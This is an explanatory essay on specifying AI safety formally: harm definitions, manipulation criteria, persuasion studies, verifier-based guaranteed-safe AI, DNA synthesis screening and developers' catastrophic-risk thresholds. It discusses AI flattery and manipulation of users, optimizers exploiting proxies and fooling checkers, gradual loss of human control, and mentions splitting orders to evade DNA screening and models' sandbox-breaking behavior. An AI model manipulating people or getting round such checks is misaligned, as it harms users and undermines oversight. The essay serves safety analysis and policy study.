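Whether a painful operation that saves a life counts as harm can depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose full health has a utility of 1, survival with weeks of pain 0.7, and death 0, with a default of 1. If the model contains only the operation and the outcome, the alternative to operating is death, which is worse than pain, so the surgeon does no harm. If the model also has a variable for "the tumor kills the patient", that variable is false because the surgeon removed the tumor. Holding it at false while canceling the operation leaves the patient healthy and free of pain, so the operation now counts as a harm. It is still not a strict harm, because without it the patient would have died. A rule for a surgical robot should therefore forbid strict harm, since a rule against plain harm could forbid the operation.

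Even the rule "never cause strict harm" can be impossible to obey. Suppose an agent must choose which of two children to save. If it saves the first, we can consider a counterfactual in which it chooses the second but the first child's survival is held fixed, so both live. Saving the first child is therefore a strict harm, and by the same reasoning so is saving the second.

### Who supplies the numbers

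People have to choose the default, the utilities and the list of available actions. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default, because they expect reasonable people to disagree about it. For example, people may disagree about whether a doctor harms a dying patient in great pain by ending their life. The utilities need not be those of the person affected. If a parent refuses a child ice cream, the parent's ranking of the outcomes may be the better one to use.

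The list of actions can matter just as much. In one example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car 8 seconds before it would crash into it. Its standard procedure gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so there isn't enough time, and the car swerves into the safety fence and injures him slightly. The manufacturer's model has two options, the fence or a worse crash, and under it the car harmed Bob but not strictly. Bob believes he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. His model includes alerting him as a third option, in which he is unhurt, so the harm is strict. The definition can't determine which model is right, because that depends on whether Bob could have avoided the crash.

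Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them never counts as doing harm, even if the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug. Richens and his co-authors object in turn to using a default utility, because an action can cause an outcome below it without people wanting to call the action harmful.

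Under either definition, a computer can determine whether there was harm once people have made the modeling choices. The computation is intractable in the worst case, but Beckers and colleagues expect most models of harm to have only a few variables. For a car on a highway, an engineer could probably set the options, utilities and defaults in advance. For a general assistant, each new request may need a new causal model and a new default, so someone would still have to judge case by case what to put into the formula.

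### A claimed proof that harm cannot be specified

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can be complete. Let $O$ be the true classification of states as harmful or harmless, and $I$ the information in a specification. The entropy $H(O)$ measures uncertainty about the classification in bits, and the mutual information $I(O;I)$ measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that, whenever harm is external to the system,

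$$I(O;I)<H(O)$$

In the proof sketch, a perfect specification would need $I(O;I)=H(O)$, which means that $I$ fully determines $O$. But $O$ is external to the system and therefore contains information that $I$ lacks, so no specification is perfect.

The first step assumes the conclusion. Your phone number is external to your friend's address book, but the book can still contain every digit.

A small case makes the error plain. Suppose a warehouse robot has eight possible actions, a safety committee decides that two of them are harmful, and an engineer copies the decisions into a table. For an action picked at random, the entropy is

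$$H(O)=\tfrac14\log_2 4+\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac43\approx 0.81$$

The table always matches the committee's verdict, so the mutual information equals the entropy, 0.81 bits, and the theorem is false here. It also fails if the uncertainty is about which of the 256 possible sets of labels the committee will choose. If all are equally likely, the entropy is 8 bits, and the finished table contains 8 bits. If the committee finds every action harmless, $H(O)$ is zero, so the theorem would require negative mutual information, which is impossible.

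Later in the same paper, Young writes the inequality with $\le$. That version is true of any two variables and allows a perfect specification.

Young could reply that the committee's labels are only an opinion about harm. The difficulty would then be that people don't know or don't agree what harm is, and Young's second idea, "semantic entropy", fits this better. It measures how much people vary in the meaning they attach to a word. If half of them take "harm" to mean physical injury, a quarter emotional distress and a quarter economic damage, its semantic entropy is 1.5 bits. Young's example is a triage system told to minimize harm that must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with a severe injury.

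Disagreement does give a valid inequality. Let $O$ now be the verdict of a randomly chosen person on a randomly chosen case $X$. A specification that considers only the case can't remove more uncertainty than the case itself does:

$$I(O;I)\le H(O)-H(O\mid X)<H(O)$$

The last step holds if people disagree about at least one case that can come up. If 60 percent would treat the five patients and 40 percent would treat the one, no table can match the verdicts of more than 60 percent. A hospital can still decide once whose verdict counts, and a table can then match that verdict perfectly. Disagreement therefore requires a political choice, but the specification can still be written.

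Harm is hard to specify in open domains because nobody has a rule that covers every case, and people have no settled opinion about situations that nobody has imagined. The infinite number of cases is not itself an obstacle, since the formula for a sorted list covers infinitely many lists. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, claims only that "external, ambiguous" concepts can't be fully specified. For a system that can meet almost any situation, this is probably right as a prediction about what people will manage to write down, but not as a theorem of information theory. Young's practical advice, to build systems that stay safe when their specification is incomplete, doesn't depend on the theorem.

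### Four ingredients of manipulation

Harm is also one of four ingredients that Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found in existing definitions of manipulation:

- Incentive: the system gets more reward in training if it changes what people believe, want or do.
- Intent: the system's behavior comes from some reasoning or planning about how the influence serves its objective.
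- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them.
- Harm: the influence is bad for the person.

An engineer can compute only a system's incentives from a causal diagram, which has arrows from the system's decisions to whatever they affect, and from there to its reward. The system has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from a decision through that thing to the reward, and a program can find such paths quickly. For example, if a video recommender is rewarded for watch time, one path leads from today's recommendation through the user's tastes to next month's watch time.

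People still have to draw the diagram, and they may disagree about where a user's beliefs end and preferences begin. An incentive to influence users also isn't the same as manipulation, since a system may never learn to act on it, and a useful system may need it. For instance, software that chooses math exercises to improve learning would be useless without an incentive to change what students believe.

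The other three ingredients, intent, covertness and harm, need more than the arrows of a causal diagram. Intent depends on the system's utility function and beliefs, which researchers can't read directly from a language model. They could measure covertness by asking users whether they noticed any influence, but the question itself may prompt a "yes". Harm needs a baseline, as it did for Beckers and colleagues. To say that a recommender distorted someone's politics, one has to decide how their politics would have changed without it, and "without it" could mean random videos, a rival's recommender or no platform at all.

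### An advertisement, a warning and a flatterer

| | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized shoe advertisement | Yes | Yes | Partial: the buyer recognizes an advertisement, but not why it appeared just then | Depends on the buyer |
| Doctor's true but frightening warning about smoking | Yes | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Chatbot that flatters users to get good ratings | Yes | Unclear | Often | Depends on what the user does next |

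All three cases have the same causal diagram, in which a message changes a person's state of mind, which changes their decision, which changes a payoff. This diagram is the only part an engineer can compute, and it doesn't distinguish the doctor from the flatterer.

True statements can still be used to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about recent crashes, all of them real. A doctor who warns you about a health risk may also use true facts to frighten you into a decision, but the doctor's facts give a fair picture of the risk, and you know why the doctor is telling you. To state the first difference formally, someone would have to define a fair picture for every topic. Even that might not settle every case. Carroll and colleagues note that graphic images of the dangers of smoking may add no information for most people,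 yet they don't consider these images clearly manipulative.

The chatbot that flatters users is hardest to classify. Training on users' approval may have rewarded praise without any planning by the chatbot, so a definition that requires intent could fail to count its flattery as manipulation. A definition that doesn't require intent would also cover harm that a system did once by accident. Harm also depends on the user, since the same compliment might cheer up one person and persuade another to put their savings into a bad business.

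### The wording of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". For the ban to apply, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that several of these conditions must hold together.

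The EU AI Act doesn't mention incentives. It doesn't require intent either, since an effect is enough, and under *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage of the Act, a company need not have intended significant harm. Carroll and colleagues think that influence you notice and don't accept is coercion rather than manipulation, but under the recital, a technique can be manipulative even if people are aware of it, provided that they can't resist it.

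The phrase about a decision that someone "would not have otherwise taken" relies on the same counterfactual test as the obvious definition of harm, so it has the same weakness. If two chatbots each push a man toward a ruinous loan, and either one alone would have persuaded him, then on a literal reading neither caused a decision that he would not otherwise have taken.

According to the recital, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not manipulative in itself, and the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment. This covers most shoe advertisements and probably the doctor's warning, if the doctor is an AI system used in treatment. For the flattering chatbot, a regulator or court has to decide case by case whether terms such as "appreciably" and "significant" apply. The ban became enforceable in August 2025, and about six months later no authority had announced any action under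 it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### Measuring influence without judging it

The size of an influence is much easier to define than manipulation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in rating with the change after a chat on a neutral topic.

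| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence. The effects had faded a lot five to ten months later, when the AI's effect on attitudes was 1.9 points and the effect on new donations was undetectable.

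The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up.

None of these figures, including the shift of about 13 points, establishes whether the AI manipulated anyone, because that depends on the definition of manipulation. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade by giving information, which sounds like ordinary argument. But nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a machine, and some of the information was false. The AI did manipulate them if a hidden identity is enough, but it may not have if manipulation has to bypass reasoning.

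A developer could turn the measurement into a formal specification:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{shift after talking to the system}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{shift after a neutral chat}]\le 5$$

People would need to choose the topics, the population and the 5-point limit only once, and an experiment could then estimate whether a system complies. This condition would forbid a chatbot that persuades many smokers to quit with accurate facts, but permit one that shifts everyone's views by 4 points with lies. Because it limits only the average, a system could also comply while seriously harming a few people. The condition makes more sense for narrow uses, such as contested political questions before an election, where people might reasonably want to limit even honest persuasion if one company's system did most of it.

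## Avoiding catastrophe by limits on physical outcomes

A 5-point limit on average persuasion is exact because it doesn't specify which persuasion counts as manipulation. Some researchers want to limit catastrophe similarly, by requiring a powerful AI system to keep certain physical events very unlikely, such as a pandemic that kills millions. This requirement could be stated without first defining harm, honesty or good values.

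The computer scientist David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, set out this idea in a forum post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. The worst catastrophes are large physical events, such as the deaths of billions of people.
2. People can describe these events exactly without agreeing on what makes a life or a society good.
3. With a world model, they can therefore require a system to keep the probability of each event below a chosen limit.
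4. A system that meets this requirement is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

Dalrymple calls his version of the claim the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with what is permitted or forbidden). According to this hypothesis, there is a set of features of possible futures that people can understand, each with a value of zero or less, and keeping all of them near zero would make humanity's survival very likely. One feature might be the negative of the number of people who die by violence.

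According to the forum post *Safety First*, he thought that "we do not need to load much ethics or aesthetics" to find such features. He wanted to base them on boundaries that an AI must not cross, such as the boundary between a person's body and its surroundings. He expected this to protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* quotes his view that aligning an AI with everything "good and beautiful" is probably not essential for dealing with AI risk.

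The second step is easier to accept than any definition of harm in the previous section, because people who disagree about tipping or euthanasia still agree that a billion deaths from a new virus would be a catastrophe. The difficulties are in the other steps.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general design for such systems. The design combines a world model, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier. The verifier's guarantee holds only if the world model is right. The shield that checked a car's actions against a braking formula is a small example of this design. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks each output before anyone acts on it.

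They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Bridge engineers had a similar problem. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade.

The paper ranks each of the three components by how much safety it would provide if built successfully. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read, and the paper treats only levels 8 to 10 as strong. World models range from none at all, through a trained black-box simulator, to models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. Specifications have eight levels, and the paper applies each one to a machine that makes DNA.

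| Level | Specification | Example for a DNA synthesizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The machine makes whatever anyone orders |
| 1 | Human judges use their intuition | Experts look at each order |
| 2 | Plain language, which a black-box AI interprets | A language model applies the rule "make nothing dangerous" |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for limited properties | A list of forbidden pathogens and a matching rule |
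| 4 | Logic in which neural networks supply some concepts | "Make nothing that this classifier calls a pathogen" |
| 5 | Many parts that an AI writes and people audit | A definition of "dangerous sequence" built from audited parts |
| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A complete hand-written definition of "dangerous sequence" |
| 7 | Everything people want, in every context | A verdict on each sequence that weighs all its uses |

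Level 1 relies on case-by-case judgment, and level 2 uses a model to make those judgments. From level 3 upward, people make one-time choices, and level 4 uses a reference network with the weaknesses described earlier. Level 3 is as exact as level 7 but covers less. Dalrymple's hypothesis is, in effect, that preventing catastrophe doesn't require level 7.

### A machine that refuses listed pathogens

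A DNA synthesizer is a machine that builds DNA from a written sequence. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. They propose to stop the attack at each stage with machines that require proofs, so that "DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety". Dalrymple and colleagues list a narrower goal, a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, among the tasks that don't need a complex specification.

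Let $L$ be a list of forbidden sequences, and let $\text{match}$ measure how similar two sequences are. The rule is:

$$G\,[\,\text{machine makes } s \Rightarrow \forall \ell\in L:\ \text{match}(s,\ell)<\theta\,]$$

People choose the list, the similarity measure and the threshold $\theta$ once, and a computer can then decide whether each order complies. The rule needs almost no world model because it concerns what the machine makes, not how the product affects people.

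Companies that sell DNA already do something similar. According to *CRC-Screen* (2026), they compare orders with curated lists of pathogens and toxins and send suspicious orders to human reviewers. A fully automatic rule would have to decide those cases by a similarity threshold alone. A low threshold would block vaccine researchers who need a harmless part of a listed virus, and a high one would miss more of the dangerous variants.

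The rule also leaves out three things that matter for preventing a pandemic:

- **Sequences that aren't on the list.** Nobody can list a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. *CRC-Screen* also warns that proteins redesigned by AI can differ enough from listed ones to escape matching while keeping their function.
- **Assembly from harmless-looking parts.** The formula checks each sequence separately. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that customers may be able to evade screening by dividing a hazardous sequence among several orders. An engineer could extend the rule to everything one machine has ever made, but the parts could come from several machines. The condition would then have to cover all their records together, which requires cooperation between companies.
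- **The physical machine.** A proof about a design doesn't establish that the machine in a particular laboratory matches it, or that nobody has replaced its control chip. This problem is growing, because small benchtop synthesizers let a laboratory make DNA without a company to screen the order.

For the last problem, Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that checks a proof of compliance before it acts. Dalrymple and colleagues add sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys. They concede that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, so the proofs would have to cover the chips and sensors too.

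### How errors in the world model add up

The broader goal, a low probability of a pandemic, does need a world model, and the model will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the chance that it is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a verifier has proved that the system obeys its specification for $n$ steps in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the system should then obey it in the real world with a probability of at least

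$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and there are a million steps, this is about $1/e$, or 37 percent. At one step per second, a million steps take less than 12 days.

This figure is a lower bound on the chance of avoiding disaster. Disaster would occur less than 63 percent of the time, because most errors in a world model would be harmless. But a regulator who wants a guarantee can't assume that an error will be harmless. Guaranteeing a 99 percent chance of safety over a million steps requires an error rate of about one in 100 million per step. Confirming this rate by observation, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 300 million steps without an error, or more than nine years at one step per second.

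Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how long a system may run before someone verifies it again. With $\varepsilon$ still at one in a million, the guarantee over 10,000 steps is 99 percent. Over 100 such periods in a row, it falls back to 37 percent unless people find and correct the model's errors in between. They therefore also suggest a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system when the two disagree. This works well for errors that give some warning, but a new virus might give none until people were already infected.

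### Whether anyone can model the physical world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach in the near term. It starts with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the rover's software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave about four fifths of it.

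Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, using a model of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. The proof would also require knowing the body's starting state, and a scan of one millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes.

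In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software-testing library, estimates that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He also objects to the three-part design in general. Its supporters still have to convince others that the world model matches the world, so in his view they have only moved the problem. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

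Omohundro replied to Dickson that he wants much simpler controls. He agreed that nobody can yet tell whether an arbitrary sequence is harmful, but noted that anyone can buy a synthesizer with no controls for a few thousand dollars. He suggested that a government body could cryptographically sign approved sequences, and the machine could refuse to make unsigned ones. The proof would then establish only that the machine follows this rule. Another reader of Dickson's post similarly called the simulation of whole bodies a straw man, because the proposal was to block certain pathogens.

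This reply successfully defends the narrower proposal but abandons the stronger one from 2023, which did call for designs that are provably safe for humans. Dickson is right about that version. Existing methods can readily prove that a machine checks signatures, at least as far as its software is concerned, but such a proof does not show that the body signing a sequence has judged it correctly.

Omohundro also argued that physicists already know the exact laws behind all everyday phenomena, which gives engineers a basis for exact models. Even if that is true, it doesn't help much here, because Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

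Their best answer to the general objection is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can examine and reject them. They also argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity must be able to predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This is plausible, but people may not be able to read the AI's model, and a verifier may not be able to use it. A safety proof also has to cover every plan the system might choose, while an attacker needs only one plan that works.

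### Proxies under strong optimization

If nobody can specify a dangerous outcome directly, people will use a proxy. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm may agree with human judgment in ordinary situations but fail once a system optimizes against it. This is a form of Goodhart's law, often put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They cite several mathematical studies of the effect. Simple arithmetic is enough to show how it arises.

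Suppose a factory spends $x$ of its 100 hours on production and the remaining $100-x$ on safety maintenance. People value the outcome at $x(100-x)$, but the system is scored only on $x$.

| Hours of production (the score) | What people want |
|---|---|
| 10 | 900 |
| 30 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 0 |

Up to 50 hours, the proxy and the true objective rise together, so anyone who tested only a weak optimizer would think the proxy was excellent. A strong optimizer goes to 100 hours and does no maintenance.

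A proxy can also fail when it includes everything that matters but gets the weights slightly wrong. Let the true value be $3a+2b$ and the proxy $3a+b$. Raising $a$ by 1 and lowering $b$ by 2 increases the proxy by 1 and reduces the true value by 1. If a system can change the features freely, such a change exists whenever the two sets of weights are not proportional. A nearly correct proxy leaves fewer such changes, but a good enough optimizer can still find them.

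A limit on outcomes partly avoids the problem because, unlike a score to maximize, it can be satisfied completely. Dalrymple and colleagues require this of specifications so that the pressure to optimize ends once they are met. If a system has kept the risk of a pandemic below the limit, lowering the risk further does not satisfy the specification any better, so there is no pressure to find strange ways to do so.

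The system still has a task, though, and it can search for the best plan that the specification allows. Suppose it compares 5,000 harmless plans with 5,000 harmful ones, and a checker based on a proxy rejects all but one in 1,000 of the harmful plans. About five of them pass. If the system chose at random among the approved plans, the chance of a harmful one would be about 0.1 percent. But suppose the harmful plans do the task better because they cut corners. The system then picks a harmful plan whenever at least one has passed, and if the checker's errors are independent, the probability of that is

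$$1-0.999^{5000}\approx 0.993$$

The same selection makes the estimate of $\varepsilon$ unreliable. An error rate measured in ordinary operation no longer applies when a planner searches for plans that look excellent in the world model, since some will look that way only because the model is wrong about them. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

### Rules that are stricter than necessary

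If people can't specify the exact boundary between safe and dangerous, they can draw a cruder one well inside the safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues call for rules that are sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world or to learn about it. A ban on all connections from a secret is the same kind of rule, since it also rejects some networks that leak nothing.

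Omohundro's signature rule works this way too:

$$G\,[\,\text{machine makes } s \Rightarrow \text{signed}(s)\,]$$

The rule has two big advantages over a list of forbidden sequences. It covers pathogens that nobody has thought of, because the machine blocks everything by default, and it is simple enough to prove.

The drawback is that someone has to approve every new sequence. If a laboratory wants to test 10,000 variants of an enzyme and a committee spends ten minutes on each, the committee needs about 1,700 hours, or more than 40 working weeks. The committee could approve whole classes of sequences instead, but the rule defining a class could let in a dangerous sequence. Either way, the formula still depends on human judgment about which sequences should be signed.

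A machine that makes nothing satisfies every rule so far. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this in their example by also requiring the system to identify and accept sequences that could benefit people. That requirement is sensible, but it brings back the question of what is good for people, which the argument was meant to avoid.

How much usefulness people should give up depends on the danger. For a machine that could start a pandemic, a delay of some weeks seems acceptable, and biological laboratories already accept committees and inspections. A general assistant may lose most of its value, as some office agents did when policy checks stopped them from completing half their tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize that developers have an incentive to skip costly safety measures. They expect the cost per system to fall once people have written good specifications, but a strict rule will still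 prevent useful work in every new system.

### Losing control without a physical event

The first step of the argument, that catastrophes are large physical events, seems false for some of the outcomes people fear. Suppose governments and companies gradually hand their decisions to AI systems, until people can no longer take back control. Every physical event along the way could be ordinary, such as officials signing contracts, legislators voting, and people following advice on their screens. Nobody would have to die, so this could happen without violating a limit on deaths.

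*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a forum post about Dalrymple's proposal, expresses doubt that any finite set of rules would ensure existential safety. The example does not prove this, since someone could add a feature for this case, such as "people can still switch the system off". An engineer can specify and test a switch, but a switch that people are free to use looks the same as one they have been persuaded never to touch. To tell these cases apart, the specification would have to define when people's choices are their own, which again requires defining manipulation.

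The world model has a related problem because it has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model can allow a whole set of possible human behaviors, rather than predict one, and require the system to be safe for all of them. This works well for a pedestrian, who might step in any direction, but not for persuasion. If the set includes people who hand over control when asked, no system that talks to people will pass, and if it excludes them, the proof leaves out the danger it was meant to rule out.

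### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to build this kind of system has been Safeguarded AI, a program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the program's budget as £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The organizers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a specification. They set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the necessary machine learning.

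In November 2025, ARIA canceled that part. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He therefore thought many of the abilities the program needed would soon arrive without its help. The program would instead extend its open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. As a first demonstration, he favored a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet. An American military research program had already shown that verified software, including the core of an operating system on a crewed helicopter, could withstand sustained attacks by testers.

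Nora Ammann now directs the program, which published its second thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program now aims to make society more resilient. It starts with cybersecurity, and she hopes to extend it to energy, transport and medical devices. ARIA has called for proposals from teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will then attack that software.

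This is a reasonable retreat from the most ambitious version of the idea. "Nobody gets in without valid credentials" is much easier to state exactly than "no pandemic", and the system it describes is mostly software. A verified firewall would reduce the risk from one route to catastrophe, but it would not test whether a list of physical limits is enough to keep humanity safe.

The new thesis keeps the larger ambition in its account of specifications. One example is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. It could be written as

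$$\Pr[\text{harm}\mid\text{system acts}]-\Pr[\text{harm}\mid\text{nothing done}]\le\varepsilon$$

To use the formula, people must still list the harmful outcomes and define "nothing done". Suppose an AI balances an electricity grid. The chance of a blackout on a given day might be 90 percent if nobody balanced the grid, but 0.01 percent with today's operators. An AI that caused a blackout on one day in a hundred would easily pass against the first baseline but fail against the second, unless $\varepsilon$ were about a percentage point or more. As with the default in definitions of harm, people can choose this baseline once for a grid, but perhaps not for a general-purpose system.

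Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and concludes that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A small proof checker can verify a proof written by an untrusted AI, but people still have to check the specification. The funding program therefore also supports tools that search for surprising cases a specification allows, and research on how the people affected by a system can jointly decide which risks to accept.

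## Which properties the main catastrophic risks depend on

Regulators and developers have already listed the AI risks they consider most serious. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks under the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign commit to keeping the risks "acceptable" (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), and each company decides what is acceptable for its own models.

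Developers' thresholds mostly describe what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and automated research. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covered biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with High and Critical levels for each.

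Developers use capability thresholds to decide when to add safeguards. But preventing the catastrophe depends on whether anyone can get dangerous help from the model, since a model that knows how to make a weapon does no damage if nobody can get it to share that knowledge.

| Risk | Property that would prevent it | What one-time choices can state | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model doesn't make such weapons much easier to obtain | A limit on how much it improves results in a fixed test | Whether an answer would help an attacker or a vaccine researcher |
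| Cyber offense | The model doesn't attack systems without permission or help others do so | Which machines it may contact | Whether a person looking for a flaw means to fix it |
| Loss of control | The model stays within its authority and has no hidden objective | A list of permitted actions | Whether a permitted action is what the user wanted |
| Harmful manipulation | The model doesn't bypass people's own judgment | A limit on average influence | Whether the influence was fair |
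| Runaway AI research | People can check each model before it helps build the next | A waiting period | Whether the checks were good enough |

For manipulation, the exact part misses most of what people fear, as the 5-point limit on average persuasion showed.

### How much a model helps a weapon-maker

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is whether a model would "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. A developer could make this exact:

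$$\Pr[\text{success}\mid\text{model}]-\Pr[\text{success}\mid\text{internet only}]\le\delta$$

People would choose the tasks, the participants and $\delta$ once, and a randomized trial could then estimate the difference. In a trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Among those with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet.

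That is about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial is weak evidence either way. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points, which means the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. The models were also from mid-2025, and as of October 2026 there seemed to be no comparable trial of newer ones.

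Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts whom novel weapons require. Under Anthropic's definition of this second threshold, the weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19, and the experts number perhaps in the hundreds. But nobody could responsibly test this by having teams try to build such a weapon, so someone has to judge what a model's performance on safer tasks implies.

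Even a perfect trial wouldn't determine which individual answers to withhold. Anthropic leaves that to classifiers, which are reference networks with the weaknesses described earlier. The classifiers block most biology research tasks in the public version of the model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organizations that pass a review can apply for a version with fewer restrictions.

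### The same skill in attack and defense

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this means the model could find new vulnerabilities and develop attacks on secure systems without human help, given the right tools and access.

Defenders want much the same ability. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, and Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find and fix flaws in Firefox. A rule against finding vulnerabilities would stop Mozilla as well as attackers. Anthropic therefore gives only vetted customers access to the full abilities. "Only customers on this list get access" is an exact rule, but someone has to judge each applicant, and a vetted customer can still have a dishonest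 employee.

### Judging whether AI research has doubled in speed

Anthropic worries about automated AI research partly because it could make all the other threats develop very quickly. The company will consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the rate of AI progress, meaning two years of normal progress in one year. For example, if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

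The comparison is with two rates: the one Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Part of this is exact once people choose a benchmark index and a baseline period:

$$\frac{\text{current rate of progress}}{\text{rate without AI's help}}\ge 2$$

But nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be progressing today without AI, so the company has to estimate it.

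METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between the two figures illustrates why Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that the threshold concerns the rate of progress and not researchers' productivity.

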